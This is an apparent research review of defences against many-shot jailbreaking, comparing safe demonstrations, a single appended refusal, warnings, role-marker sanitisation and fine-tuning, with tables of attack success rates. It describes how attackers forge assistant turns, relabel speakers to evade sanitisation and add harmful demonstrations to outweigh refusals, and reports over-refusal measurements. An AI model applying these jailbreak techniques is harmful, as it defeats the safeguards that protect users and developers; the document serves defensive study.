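Here the two refusals mean that the attacker needs about four extra examples. Interpolating the percentages directly, instead of using log-odds, gives almost the same answers, 2.3 and 3.7.

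This estimate is crude and comes from one old model with seven billion parameters. The same method gives an offset of only about 0.7 at a rate of 36%, so the offset doesn't rise smoothly with the success rate. Between five and ten harmful demonstrations, the defended rate rose by about four percentage points per demonstration, so even a two-point error in one measurement would move the estimate by half a demonstration.

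Diminishing returns could explain why the offset was larger at 56% than at 45%. If later harmful demonstrations add less evidence than early ones, an attacker who already uses many must add more to cancel the same two refusals. For example, suppose the evidence on each side grows with the square root of its number of demonstrations, which applies Bigelow and colleagues' curve with α = 0.5 to each side separately. An attack that needs nine harmful demonstrations without a defence would then need (√9 + √2)² ≈ 19.5 against two refusals. The offset would be more than ten rather than two, and larger still on a model that is harder to break without the defence. Three attack sizes on Vicuna are too few to tell whether real offsets grow like this.

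If the defended log-odds kept rising at the same pace, getting back to 87% would take about twenty harmful demonstrations. That is more than the 15 that fit in Vicuna's context window, but far fewer than would fit in a current model's.

The test probably understates what a determined attacker could do, because Wei and colleagues drew the harmful demonstrations at random instead of choosing them to suit the request and the defence.

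### Later tests with both sets present

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* includes ICD with ten safe demonstrations as a baseline defence against many-shot jailbreaking. It uses LlamaGuard-3, a model trained to classify unsafe content, to evaluate the replies. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, ICD | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, ICD |
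|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 55.0 | 74.8 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 34.0 | 43.5 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |

ICD helped a little on the two open models. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the change was less than a point, too small to distinguish from chance, but the attack rarely worked on them anyway. Ten refusals lowered Llama-3.1's log-odds on HarmBench by about 0.35, much less than the 1.7 drop from two refusals on Vicuna against ten harmful demonstrations. If every refusal had the same strength, ten should have lowered the log-odds far more than two.

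The comparison is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about the size of the attack. It labels these results as using 32 harmful demonstrations, but a later experiment that varies the number reports 63.5% for Llama-3.1 with 64 and 39.5% for Qwen2.5 with 256. In that experiment, Qwen2.5's rate with 32 is only 22.0%. ICD may therefore have been tested against far more than 32 harmful demonstrations. The paper also doesn't state where in the prompt the ten refusals appeared, and it tested ICD only with ten, so its results can't be used to calculate an offset.

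ICD did much better in Chen and colleagues' 2025 test, where it more than halved the success rate of an attack with 50 harmful demonstrations. That test included the same two open models, so the choice of models alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The two studies used different judges, and their demonstrations may also have differed in wording and position.

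## Where in the prompt the safe examples stand

Studies of ICD may disagree partly because they put their refusals in different places in the prompt, and a developer can easily change that placement. The shopping company's system message comes first, but the company can also add text after the customer's message, because its software builds the full list of messages before sending it to the model. An attacker who controls only the user's message then no longer controls how the prompt ends. If the attacker has API access, only the model's maker could add text at the end.

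### Reading from left to right

Most language models process text in one direction, so earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones, as *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) explains. If a question comes before background material, the model processes the question without the background. The paper proposes sending the whole prompt twice, so that the second copy can draw on all of the first. When Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models answered without reasoning, repetition won 47 of 70 comparisons and lost none. With reasoning switched on, it made little difference.

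Order matters for examples too. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) put the same block of five examples at the start or end of the system prompt, or at the start or end of the user's message. Across ten open models and eight ordinary tasks, the end of the user's message, the only position after the query, changed the most answers and usually gave the worst results. With Llama-3 3B, examples at the start of the system prompt improved 42% of answers to the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 11% when they followed the query. With Llama-3 70B, the pattern on these problems reversed, with 21.5% improved at the start and 88% at the end.

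None of these tasks involved refusing. If examples of refusal work the same way as ordinary examples, a developer with a small model should put them first, as ICD does.

### One refusal after the query

SafeEnd, the defence proposed in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, places one safe demonstration after the user's query. In the demonstration, a user asks how to get around a system's security checks, and the assistant declines in two short sentences. The researchers use the same demonstration for every model, attack and benchmark. They adapted the idea from earlier work that repaired fine-tuned models by training them on a single refusal.

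The table compares attack success rates, in per cent, for three positions of the safe examples in the prompt. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the attacks were many-shot jailbreaking and Crescendo, which leads a conversation towards a harmful request over several turns.

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
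| No refusal added | 63.5 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 86.2 |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0 | 69.0 | 71.5 | 80.3 |
| Middle of the attack | 42.5 | 51.2 | 55.8 | 63.0 |
| End, after the query | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A single refusal at the start of the prompt lowered the log-odds of a successful many-shot attack on HarmBench by 0.23, compared with 0.86 in the middle and 3.68 at the end. One refusal in the middle also did better than ICD's ten refusals, which left the attack success rate at 55.0%. But the middle position has little practical use, because a developer would have to find the attack inside the user's text and split it.

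The next table gives results for all four models, with the undefended rate first and the rate under SafeEnd second. PANDAS is a strengthened form of many-shot jailbreaking, and X-Teaming is another attack that works through a conversation.

| Attack and benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot, HarmBench | 63.5 → 4.2 | 39.5 → 3.5 | 10.2 → 4.5 | 10.5 → 4.2 |
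| Many-shot, AdvBench | 74.8 → 4.5 | 43.5 → 3.8 | 10.1 → 4.3 | 10.2 → 4.0 |
| PANDAS, HarmBench | 68.0 → 4.5 | 44.0 → 3.8 | 10.5 → 4.7 | 10.8 → 4.5 |
| PANDAS, AdvBench | 96.0 → 4.9 | 50.0 → 4.2 | 10.6 → 4.6 | 10.6 → 4.3 |
| Crescendo, HarmBench | 77.0 → 0.0 | 48.8 → 0.0 | 46.0 → 0.0 | 57.0 → 0.0 |
| Crescendo, AdvBench | 86.2 → 0.0 | 46.0 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 0.0 | 88.9 → 0.0 |
| X-Teaming, HarmBench | 60.0 → 0.0 | 42.0 → 0.0 | 89.3 → 0.0 | 36.4 → 0.0 |
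| X-Teaming, AdvBench | 88.0 → 0.0 | 47.5 → 0.0 | 96.2 → 0.0 | 95.7 → 0.0 |

ICD, which had reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini by less than a percentage point, did hardly better against the conversational attacks. It lowered Crescendo's success rate on AdvBench from 100% to 99% on GPT-4o. Even with MUSE, a defence that fine-tunes the model, many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1 had a 25.0% success rate on HarmBench. SafeEnd also added less delay than ICD, about 0.05 seconds compared with 0.3 seconds for a query with 64 harmful demonstrations.

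The many-shot results for GPT-4o and Gemini are weaker evidence about the defence because the attack seldom worked on these models even without it. The prompts may have been too short for the attack to be effective. GPT-4o's prompts averaged 2,649 tokens, including the refusal, or roughly 80 tokens per demonstration if there were 32 demonstrations. The longest prompts that Anil and colleagues used on Claude 2.0 had about 340 tokens per demonstration and more than six times as many demonstrations.

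The doubt about the number of demonstrations also affects how much SafeEnd helps. If Qwen2.5's undefended rate of 39.5% on HarmBench was measured with 256 demonstrations, then SafeEnd lowers the rate at 32 demonstrations from 22.0% to about 3.5%, which is still a large drop. With SafeEnd, the rate stayed at or below roughly 4% on Llama-3.1 and 3.5% on Qwen2.5 at every attack size from 32 to 256 demonstrations.

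### What a later refusal can change

The researchers explain SafeEnd with the implicit fine-tuning account that they also use for the attack. The harmful demonstrations shift the activation of the query x in one direction, and the refusal shifts it back:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x).

Like the earlier formulas, this sum ignores position, so it gives no reason for a sixteenfold difference between the start and the end.

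The sum has a more basic problem in a model that reads from left to right. Such a model computes the query's activations from the query and the text before it, so a refusal placed after the query can't change them, and ΔZ_safe(x) must be zero. It can differ from zero only if the refusal comes before the query, in the two positions where the defence did little. The plotted activations come from prompts with harmful demonstrations and no refusal, so they don't support the researchers' case, and no measurement shows the query moving back.

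An appended refusal can change everything the model computes after it, including the activations at the start of the reply, where the model can draw on both the query and the refusal. The explanation could therefore hold if it described those activations instead of the query's, but it would still need a reason why being close to the reply matters so much. A simple reason is that the latest reply in the text is now a refusal, and the model continues in the same manner.

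The size of the effect also suggests that the refusal does more than add one piece of evidence. It seems to largely reset the model's behaviour, whatever came before. Under SafeEnd, the success rates of many-shot attacks and PANDAS were all between 3.5% and 4.9%, although the undefended rates ranged from about 10% to 96%. The same two-sentence refusal lowered the log-odds of success by about 0.9 for many-shot attacks on GPT-4o (on HarmBench) and by 6.1 for PANDAS on Llama-3.1 (on AdvBench). Attacks with 256 harmful demonstrations were no more successful against it than attacks with 32.

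Refusals and ordinary examples seem to work best in different positions. This may be because an example of how to do a task can help the model interpret the question, so it should usually come first, while a refusal only needs to change how the reply starts. This explanation is a guess, since no experiment has compared the two kinds of example directly.

### Whether the model still answers the query

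A low success rate could also mean that the model has stopped replying to the user's query. The model receives the harmful demonstrations, then the query, then a second question with a refusal, before it generates a reply. The SafeEnd paper does not explain, in its main text or appendix, how the model should know which question to answer.

If the refusal is a genuine assistant turn, the conversation seems finished, with no new user message to answer. Anthropic's newer models would reject a message list that ends with an assistant turn. If the pair is plain text inside the user's message, the model has to work out that the second question is only an example. In either format, it might repeat the refusal, respond to the sample question or ask what the user wants. LlamaGuard-3 would label all of these replies safe, because it checks for unsafe content, not whether the reply addresses the query.

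An attack still fails if the assistant gives an irrelevant reply, but ordinary users would find such replies useless, so the tests on harmless requests are the best evidence about what SafeEnd does. The researchers measured over-refusal on XSTest and OKTest, two sets of harmless questions, and counted unhelpful replies as well as refusals. The table gives the rates in per cent.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | Llama-3.1-8B, OKTest | Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | Qwen2.5-7B, OKTest |
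|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9.0 | 8.0 | 19.3 | 1.6 |
| SafeEnd | 9.2 | 8.4 | 19.7 | 3.2 |
| MUSE | 28.0 | 17.0 | 25.6 | 11.6 |

Qwen2.5's rate on OKTest doubled, but from a very low level, and the other increases were under half a percentage point. If SafeEnd regularly made the models ignore the question, these rates would have risen far more. The researchers ran neither test on GPT-4o or Gemini.

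Scores on ordinary tasks also show that the models had not lost track of the question. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1 fell from 78.1 to 77.8 and GPT-4o from 93.8 to 93.6. The largest drop on any of the seven benchmarks was Gemini's, from 63.3 to 62.6 on LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents. Oddly, all 28 scores fell slightly, whereas chance variation would normally raise a few.

These small losses are surprising because Cobbina and Zhou found that placing examples after the query changed a great many answers. One short refusal on an unrelated subject may disturb a model less than five worked examples do. Average scores can also hide changes, because an answer that becomes wrong cancels one that becomes right. Cobbina and Zhou counted the individual answers that changed, and doing the same for SafeEnd would show whether its effect is as small as the averages suggest.

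The tests leave out the most informative case, a harmless request at the end of a prompt full of harmful demonstrations. If the model answered it, SafeEnd's refusal would have restored the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If the model instead refused or changed the subject, SafeEnd would be working by making the model disregard whatever came before.

The results for Crescendo and X-Teaming add to the uncertainty. SafeEnd reduced their success rates to 0.0% in all sixteen combinations of attack, model and benchmark, including some where the undefended rate was above 95%. Both attacks build on the model's earlier replies, so a refusal after every message could stop the conversation from developing. The paper doesn't specify whether SafeEnd added the refusal at every turn or only at the last one.

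A developer could repeat the user's query after the refusal to give the model an obvious question to answer. The model would then process the second copy with the refusal already in its context. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* suggests that repetition alone would do little harm on ordinary tasks. But the second copy would move the refusal further from the reply, and SafeEnd's advantage may depend on the two being close.

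#### Attackers who know about the refusal

None of the four attacks in the test was designed against SafeEnd. Crescendo and X-Teaming adjust to the target's replies, but they don't plan for the particular refusal that will follow each message. An attacker could easily know about it, since the demonstration never changes and its exact wording is public. ICD gave Vicuna little protection once attacks could optimise against it. SafeEnd's figures of 0% to 5% do not come from a comparable test, and the researchers call for future work with "more adaptive adversaries".

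The attack demonstrations also matched the defence unusually closely. For consistency, the researchers began every harmful question with "How can I", and the question in the safe demonstration begins the same way, so the refusal looks like the next item in the attacker's series. A real attacker has no reason to keep to that format. The match may have helped the defence against the many-shot attacks, but it can't be the whole explanation for the defence's success, because the conversational attacks don't follow the format and still failed.

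The researchers warn that the demonstration could interact with system prompts and application-specific formatting. Developers have reason to take this warning seriously, because Wang and colleagues found that placing three refusals after one particular system prompt made most of their models less safe.

### Warnings before and after the prompt

A developer can also put an instruction at the end of the prompt. Anil and colleagues tested this on Claude 2.0 and compared it with ICD. For ICD, they collected Claude 2.0's refusals of 20 harmful questions, checked them by hand and put the same 20 question-and-refusal pairs before every attack.

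Their other defence, the Cautionary Warning Defense, adds text before and after the user's question. The opening paragraph warns the model that the question may be an attempt to trick it into going against its values. It tells the model that it may refuse, but also that the question may be harmless and it should consider the intent. A one-sentence reminder after the question tells the model to reply only if doing so doesn't conflict with its principles.

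With 205 harmful demonstrations, the attack succeeded 61% of the time against the undefended model and 54% against the model defended by ICD. The warnings reduced the rate to 2%. The pattern was similar for shorter attacks, down to eight demonstrations. In their summary for general readers, Anil and colleagues report the fall from 61% to 2% without naming the technique, but the figures match those for the warnings.

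Together, the twenty refusals lowered the log-odds by only about 0.29. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that adding more refusals as the attack grows might help, but they consider this impractical.

The main text reports these figures for deceptive requests, but the appendix describes 256 questions from every category of harm. In the main experiment, 205 demonstrations produced harmful replies to 72.7% of deceptive requests and to an average of 59% of requests across the four categories. The 61% measured here is much closer to that average, so the appendix is probably right.

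The closing warning avoids SafeEnd's ambiguity because it is an instruction about the user's question and doesn't add a second question. But the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the warning's position. Anil and colleagues always used the two warnings together, so the opening one may have contributed to the benefit. Their ICD condition also differed because it used examples of refusing instead of instructions. To separate these effects, someone would have to test warnings and refusals at each end of the prompt on the same model.

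The paper left the effect on ordinary use to future work. The prompt's opening paragraph reminds the model that a question may be harmless, which none of ICD's or SafeEnd's refusals do, but nobody measured whether the reminder prevented over-refusal. Claude 2.0 might have reached the 2% rate partly by becoming more likely to refuse any question that came with a warning.

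## Training models and formatting prompts to separate the authors

In the odds formula for mixed prompts, a stranger's compliant answer counts as much as a developer's refusal. Placing a refusal after the query changes what the model reads last, but the attacker's examples still count. A model could instead weight each demonstration by its author. Suppose it counts the developer's refusals in full and multiplies the evidence from a user's examples by w, a number between 0 and 1. The odds of harmful behaviour become

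λ/(1 − λ) · e^(Δ(wh − s)).

The weight w, which discounts the attacker's demonstrations, is added here for illustration and is not part of Wei and colleagues' model. With it, the attacker needs s/w extra harmful demonstrations to cancel s refusals. At w = 0.1, the attacker needs twenty extra demonstrations to cancel two refusals, instead of two. Twenty demonstrations fit easily in a current model's prompt, so a partial discount lengthens the attack but doesn't prevent it. At w = 0, no number of harmful demonstrations can change the odds.

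Separating the developer's text from the user's requires a prompt that marks who wrote each part, marks that users cannot forge, and a model that uses the marks to learn less from a user's examples than from the developer's. Software can do much of the marking and checking, but only training can make the model act on the marks.

### Role markers and imitation dialogue

The chat template's special tokens mark the role of each turn, and training gives the roles different meanings. Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery explain the difference in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. In training, the model sees itself obeying system messages. Assistant turns usually hold text that the model generated within limits set by its developer, while user turns can hold anything, including typos, insults and harmful requests. A model therefore has some reason to treat an assistant turn as a record of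 how it behaves.

This gives attackers a reason to forge the assistant marker. If a user types it into a message and the software converts it into the real special token, an invented reply will look like a genuine assistant turn. A host can prevent this with input sanitisation, which deletes role markers from user text before the template adds the real ones.

Sanitisation removes only the markers, so an attacker can label the speakers "Question" and "Answer" instead. The model can still infer from the alternating requests and replies which lines belong to the assistant. The host can't delete everything that looks like dialogue, because users have good reasons to paste in interviews, scripts and worked examples.

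Anil and colleagues tried three such changes on attacks made of example insults. They swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". This moved the many-shot curve up or down but hardly altered its slope. The changes also seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had not covered those formats. As the examples accumulated, the model's internal representations of the substitute labels became more like those of the real ones, so the model apparently learned the new labels' meaning from the prompt.

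Sanitisation also doesn't help when a provider, such as Anthropic, lets API customers write assistant turns. The marker on such a turn is genuine, but it shows the turn's role, not who wrote it. A provider could in principle sign every reply its model generates and treat unsigned assistant turns as the customer's text. But this would also discount the refusals that developers insert as turns for ICD, unless the provider could otherwise tell developers from attackers.

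### Fine-tuning that delays the attack

Anil and colleagues also tested whether training could make Claude models resist the examples. On log-log axes with K at zero, their power law has intercept log C and slope −α. Raising C makes a harmful reply less likely at any number of demonstrations. Lowering α makes the model learn less from each further demonstration, as it should if it discounts a user's examples.

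If training multiplies C by r, the attacker needs r^(1/α) times as many demonstrations to reach the same NLL. With the α of 0.759 estimated earlier from Claude 2.0's replies to deceptive requests, doubling C multiplies the number needed by about 2.5. With an α of 0.1, the number would grow about a thousandfold. A higher intercept can therefore greatly increase the number of demonstrations needed when the slope is shallow, but as long as K is zero and α is positive, some number will be enough.

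Ordinary safety training raised the intercept and left α unchanged, with both supervised learning and reinforcement learning (which rewards good replies instead of supplying them). The researchers then fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to attacks with up to ten demonstrations and tested it on attacks with up to thirty. The intercept rose again, and α barely changed. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of attack gave a similar result with a smaller Claude 2.0 model.

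Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window. They doubt it is a lasting solution, because combining the attack with another jailbreak can lower the intercept again.

They also found that after enough supervised training, adding harmless examples to the prompt no longer made a harmless reply more likely, though harmful examples still made a harmful reply more likely. If other models respond the same way, developers may gain little from adding ICD after this training. But the harmless examples were tested on their own. Refusals might still counteract some of the attacker's demonstrations when both appear in the same prompt.

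### Fine-tuning on disguised dialogues

Ackerman and Panickssery got a much better result by fine-tuning all layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks with 8 to 65 demonstrations of insults or 8 to 49 of harmful answers, followed by a proper reply to the last request. Half of the attacks used the model's real role tokens, while the rest put the dialogue inside a single user message with randomly chosen labels, as an attacker would to get around sanitisation. The model learned only from the final, proper reply.

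The rest of the data protected normal behaviour. It included ordinary conversations and a few number sequences to continue, with the worked examples in the user's message, so that the model would not simply stop learning from users.

The researchers then tested attacks from four sources, two of which they had not used in training. The table shows the percentage of inappropriate replies under the longest attack (48 demonstrations, or 28 for the third source), averaged over the verdicts of two judge models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo. "Sanitisation" means the attacker had to use invented labels.

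| Attack | No defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, source used in training | 45.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Harmful answers, second source | 29.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmful answers, third source | 21.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Insults | 96.5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Fine-tuning worked against every attack. Sanitisation alone prevented harmful answers just as well but did not stop most of the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that sanitisation succeeded partly because a small model struggles to understand unfamiliar labels. A larger model would understand them better, which fits what happened with Claude 2.0.

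They recommend using both measures. The evidence for combining them is mainly in the NLL curves. Each measure flattened the curve, fine-tuning often made it level, and the two together gave the flattest slopes and the highest values. The replies themselves show little extra benefit, because fine-tuning alone had already reduced failures to between 1% and 4%.

#### Effects on ordinary use

The fine-tuned model still learned from examples. It did as well as the original model on a task that required it to infer how to label strings of ones and zeros from up to 64 worked examples. This is narrow evidence, since the task resembles the number sequences in the training data. The tests did not include the harder case of a user whose legitimate examples look like an attack, such as a novelist who shows the model how a rude character talks.

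The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of 200 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests from the OR-Bench benchmark than the original model did, and it still refused truly harmful requests. Its average score on MT-Bench was 7.73, compared with 7.85 before fine-tuning, a difference within chance variation.

The fine-tuned model's style suffered in long, harmless conversations. In side-by-side comparisons, the judge models preferred the original model's replies more than twice as often, apparently because the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. But they preferred the fine-tuned model's refusals, which addressed the particular request instead of giving a stock apology. Ackerman and Panickssery expect more varied training conversations to fix the style.

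#### Why the two studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their flatter curves to the disguised dialogues in their training data, and report that the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set without them. They may be right, but the studies also differ in the lengths tested. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested on up to thirty, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery tested Llama only at lengths it had seen in training, so their flat curves don't show what happens at greater lengths.

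The researchers' projection suggests that the attack would eventually work again. For one source of harmful answers, they estimate that jailbreaks begin when the NLL falls to about 1.0, and that the fine-tuned model would reach that level at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so a 32,000-token attack is possible. For that source, at least, the training may have greatly increased the number of demonstrations the attack needs without preventing it.

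It is also doubtful that the model learned anything about authorship. In training, it practised replying properly after harmful examples, both in genuine assistant turns and in imitations of them within a user's message. It also practised learning from number sequences in a user's message. The simplest rule that fits this training is to follow examples unless they are harmful, whoever wrote them. That rule would be useful to a developer and would still apply when API customers write the assistant turns. But it is not the author-based weight w, and the researchers did not test how the model treats a developer's refusals.

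#### Marking authorship inside the model

Ackerman and Panickssery tried to mark authorship directly by adding vectors to the model's activations that labelled each piece of text as the user's or the assistant's. One vector came from their earlier work on how a model recognises its own writing, and others came from contrasting the two roles. In the unmodified model, the vectors were either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that they also disrupted ordinary use. Fine-tuning with the vectors in place did not reliably work better than fine-tuning without them.

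In case the model was unable to interpret the vectors, they trained it to do so. Given random tokens that carried either the user's vector or the assistant's, it learned to pick out the assistant's perfectly. The training did not change how it responded to many-shot attacks. A model can therefore identify the author of a text correctly and still learn from the text as before.

### Training models to rank instructions

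Model makers already train models to treat text differently according to its role, though mainly for instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach. *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), gives the original order of priority as system messages, then user messages, then tool results. OpenAI has since placed developer messages between system and user messages.

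They define the policy with sets of acceptable replies. B₀ contains every possible reply, and Cᵢ contains the replies that satisfy the i-th role, counting down from the highest. At each step,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

If the system message requires a certain data format and the user asks for French, the model can and should do both. If the user asks for a different format, the two instructions conflict, and the model should ignore the user on that point.

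Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on this policy by reinforcement learning. A second model, without safety restrictions, wrote lower-priority messages to try to make GPT-5-Mini break a rule, testing them on its current version before submitting one. The rules, such as never revealing a PIN, were simple enough for a short program to check. One group of tasks penalised refusals of harmless requests. GPT-5-Mini's average helpfulness on safety-related conversations was 77.3% with that group and 61.3% without it.

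Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In conversations where developer and user instructions conflicted, it rose from 83% to 95%. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model also resisted more attacks that contained a forged system message, so training can help against fake marks that sanitisation misses. Chat quality fell slightly, with the model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, dropping from 71% to 66%.

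Attackers who adapted still sometimes succeeded. Paid testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model specifically to target it, the attacker's success rate kept rising.

They also tested the "sandwich" defence, which repeats the higher-priority instruction after the user's text. It made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After the training, such defences improved robustness less and reduced capability more, and some made the model less robust. A developer with a well-trained model may therefore have less need to put safety text at the end of the prompt.

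#### Results for other models

*IH-Benchmark*, by McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the AI security company HiddenLayer, measured how well 32 model configurations keep to a system message when the user asks for something incompatible. On average, they followed it 84.6% of the time. Closed models averaged 88.7% and open ones 78.6%. Among the twelve models the paper reports in detail, GPT 5.4 scored highest at 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1%, and the open model Qwen 3 235B-A22B came last with 60.4%. When the user's request was compatible, the average was 96.6%, so most of the failures came from the conflict rather than an inability to do the task.

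Compliance depended on both the type of rule and its wording. Models kept to rules about permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time but obeyed a ban on all tool use only 53.2% of the time. They followed plainly stated rules in 78.3% of direct challenges, and in 93.2% when the system message also ruled out workarounds and told the model to ignore attempts to override it. A developer could add a similar sentence about example dialogues in user messages, but the study didn't test one.

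Human or automated feedback could also teach a model the wrong order of priority. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that judge models often prefer a reply that follows the user over one that follows the system message. On a set of examples with many such conflicts, most judges did worse than random guessing. Developers who use such judges to score training replies could reward the behaviour they want to remove. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by checking replies with programs.

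### Conflicting instructions and conflicting examples

None of these results shows how a model weighs a developer's refusals against a user's harmful demonstrations. McCauley and colleagues put each conflict in a single user message that asks for something the system message forbids. Guo and colleagues let their attacking model write whatever worked, which could have included invented dialogues, but they give no separate results for these. Each training example in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) has one system message and one user message.

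The older benchmark IHEval comes somewhat closer because, according to McCauley and colleagues, it includes conversation history. But the IHEval examples that *IF-RewardBench* reuses have at most two turns of dialogue, far fewer than a many-shot attack uses.

The formal policy doesn't clearly cover examples either, because a demonstration only shows a reply to some other request and doesn't define which replies are acceptable, as an instruction does. A user who pastes in fifty compliant answers hasn't told the model to do anything, so the model could follow the policy perfectly and still learn from them. The developer's refusals likewise don't forbid anything by themselves. If the developer stated the rule in the system message and used the refusals to illustrate it, the hierarchy would at least apply to the rule.

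Placement could also decide whose examples have priority. The priority order that Guo and colleagues use leaves out the assistant's earlier messages, where ICD puts its refusals and an API attacker puts harmful answers. They also tell a model that monitors replies that if two conflicting instructions have the same authority, the later one takes priority. If a model applied that rule to examples written as conversation turns, the attacker's examples would take priority because they come after the developer's. Examples inside the system or developer message should have higher priority, but no published test found for this comparison measures whether they do.

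### Training models to ignore inserted text

Consistency training teaches a model to reply to a prompt with added text as it would without that text. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested it on prompts with inserted examples, but the examples were facts about a person, not harmful requests. A long enough list of individually harmless facts about Hitler, for instance, can lead a model to answer as Hitler.

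They trained Gemma-3-27B-IT on 200 prompts with such facts about Hitler, each paired with the model's own reply to the same question without the facts. They mixed in 200 ordinary examples and tested the model on 44 personas, 43 of them new, with up to 32 facts. The model stopped taking on the personas and kept its good behaviour with harmless ones. A variant that matched the model's internal activations instead of its replies also stopped the impersonation, but worsened its behaviour with harmless personas.

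Training on replies also stopped prefilled words from making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-IT comply with harmful requests more often than usual. This suggests that a model can learn not to go along with words that somebody else put in its turn.

The benefits don't always extend to other threats. After Gemma learned to respond calmly when a user kept rejecting its answers, its attack success rate on a set of plainly harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that it had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

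The method would have to be selective if it were applied to demonstrations. A model that replied as though no examples were present would ignore the attacker's examples, but also the developer's demonstrations of refusal and any examples that a user supplied for an honest task. Position also remains a problem, because none of the training methods stopped the attack when the facts about a persona came after the question instead of before it.

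## Whether safe demonstrations give attackers a reason to add their own

Defences that rely on examples face an obvious objection. If a prompt can teach a model to refuse, it can also teach the model to comply, so a developer who adds two refusals may only lead the attacker to add two more compliant answers. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model learns from the examples in its prompt, whoever wrote them.
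2. Users can add examples.
3. Each added example costs the user very little.
4. Safe demonstrations raise the number of harmful ones that an attack needs.
5. Therefore, a rational attacker responds to safe demonstrations by adding more harmful ones.

### The premises

The first two premises mostly hold. Models seem to learn from examples regardless of who wrote them, and users can add examples in a chat window or through the API.

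Most of the effort in making a harmful demonstration goes into obtaining the compliant answer, and the attacker only has to do this once because they can reuse the same set. An attacker who already has twenty demonstrations can go from six to eight in a prompt by copying in two more.

The fourth premise depends on the model and on where the refusals are placed in the prompt. With two refusals at the start of Vicuna's prompt, the attacker needed roughly two to four more demonstrations. However, ICD made Mistral-7B accept more plainly unsafe requests, so an attacker might need fewer demonstrations against that model. Adding demonstrations did not make attacks on SafeEnd more successful.

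Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow. When an attack takes more effort, attackers can put in that effort, switch to a different attack or give up.

### Three meanings of "incentive"

Safe demonstrations might give attackers an incentive in any of three ways. The defence might create the motive for using harmful demonstrations, make attackers switch to them from other methods, or make attackers who already use them add more. The table allows a rough test. It gives success rates in per cent against Vicuna-7B on AdvBench for attacks that don't need the target model's weights.

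| Attack | No defence | Two safe demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful demonstrations | 87 | 56 |
| Five harmful demonstrations | 45 | 36 |
| GCG, transferred | 60 | 4 |
| PAIR | 59 | 48 |

Attackers clearly had a reason to add their own demonstrations before the defence existed. On one of the four models that Wei and colleagues tested, ten harmful demonstrations beat the next-best method by 27 percentage points when the prompt contained no refusals. The same was true of the other three models at the largest number of demonstrations tested. On HarmBench, with no defence in place, harmful demonstrations succeeded 59.8% of the time on average across five open models, compared with 47.6% for transferred GCG, 46.1% for TAP and 42.6% for PAIR.

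The claim about switching is partly right. With two refusals in the prompt, ten harmful demonstrations are still the best choice, but their lead over the next-best method shrinks from 27 points to 8, so the defence makes demonstrations less attractive relative to PAIR. It makes them more attractive relative to GCG. An attacker unwilling to assemble more than five demonstrations does better with a ready-made GCG string when there is no defence (60% against 45%), but far better with demonstrations when there is one (36% against 4%). PAIR would do better still against the defence, at 48%, but it takes far more effort. So the defence could push some low-effort attackers towards demonstrations.

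An attacker who has the model's weights has little reason to add demonstrations, whether or not the prompt already contains safe ones. The adaptive version of AutoDAN succeeded against Vicuna 81% of the time even with two demonstrations of refusal in the prompt.

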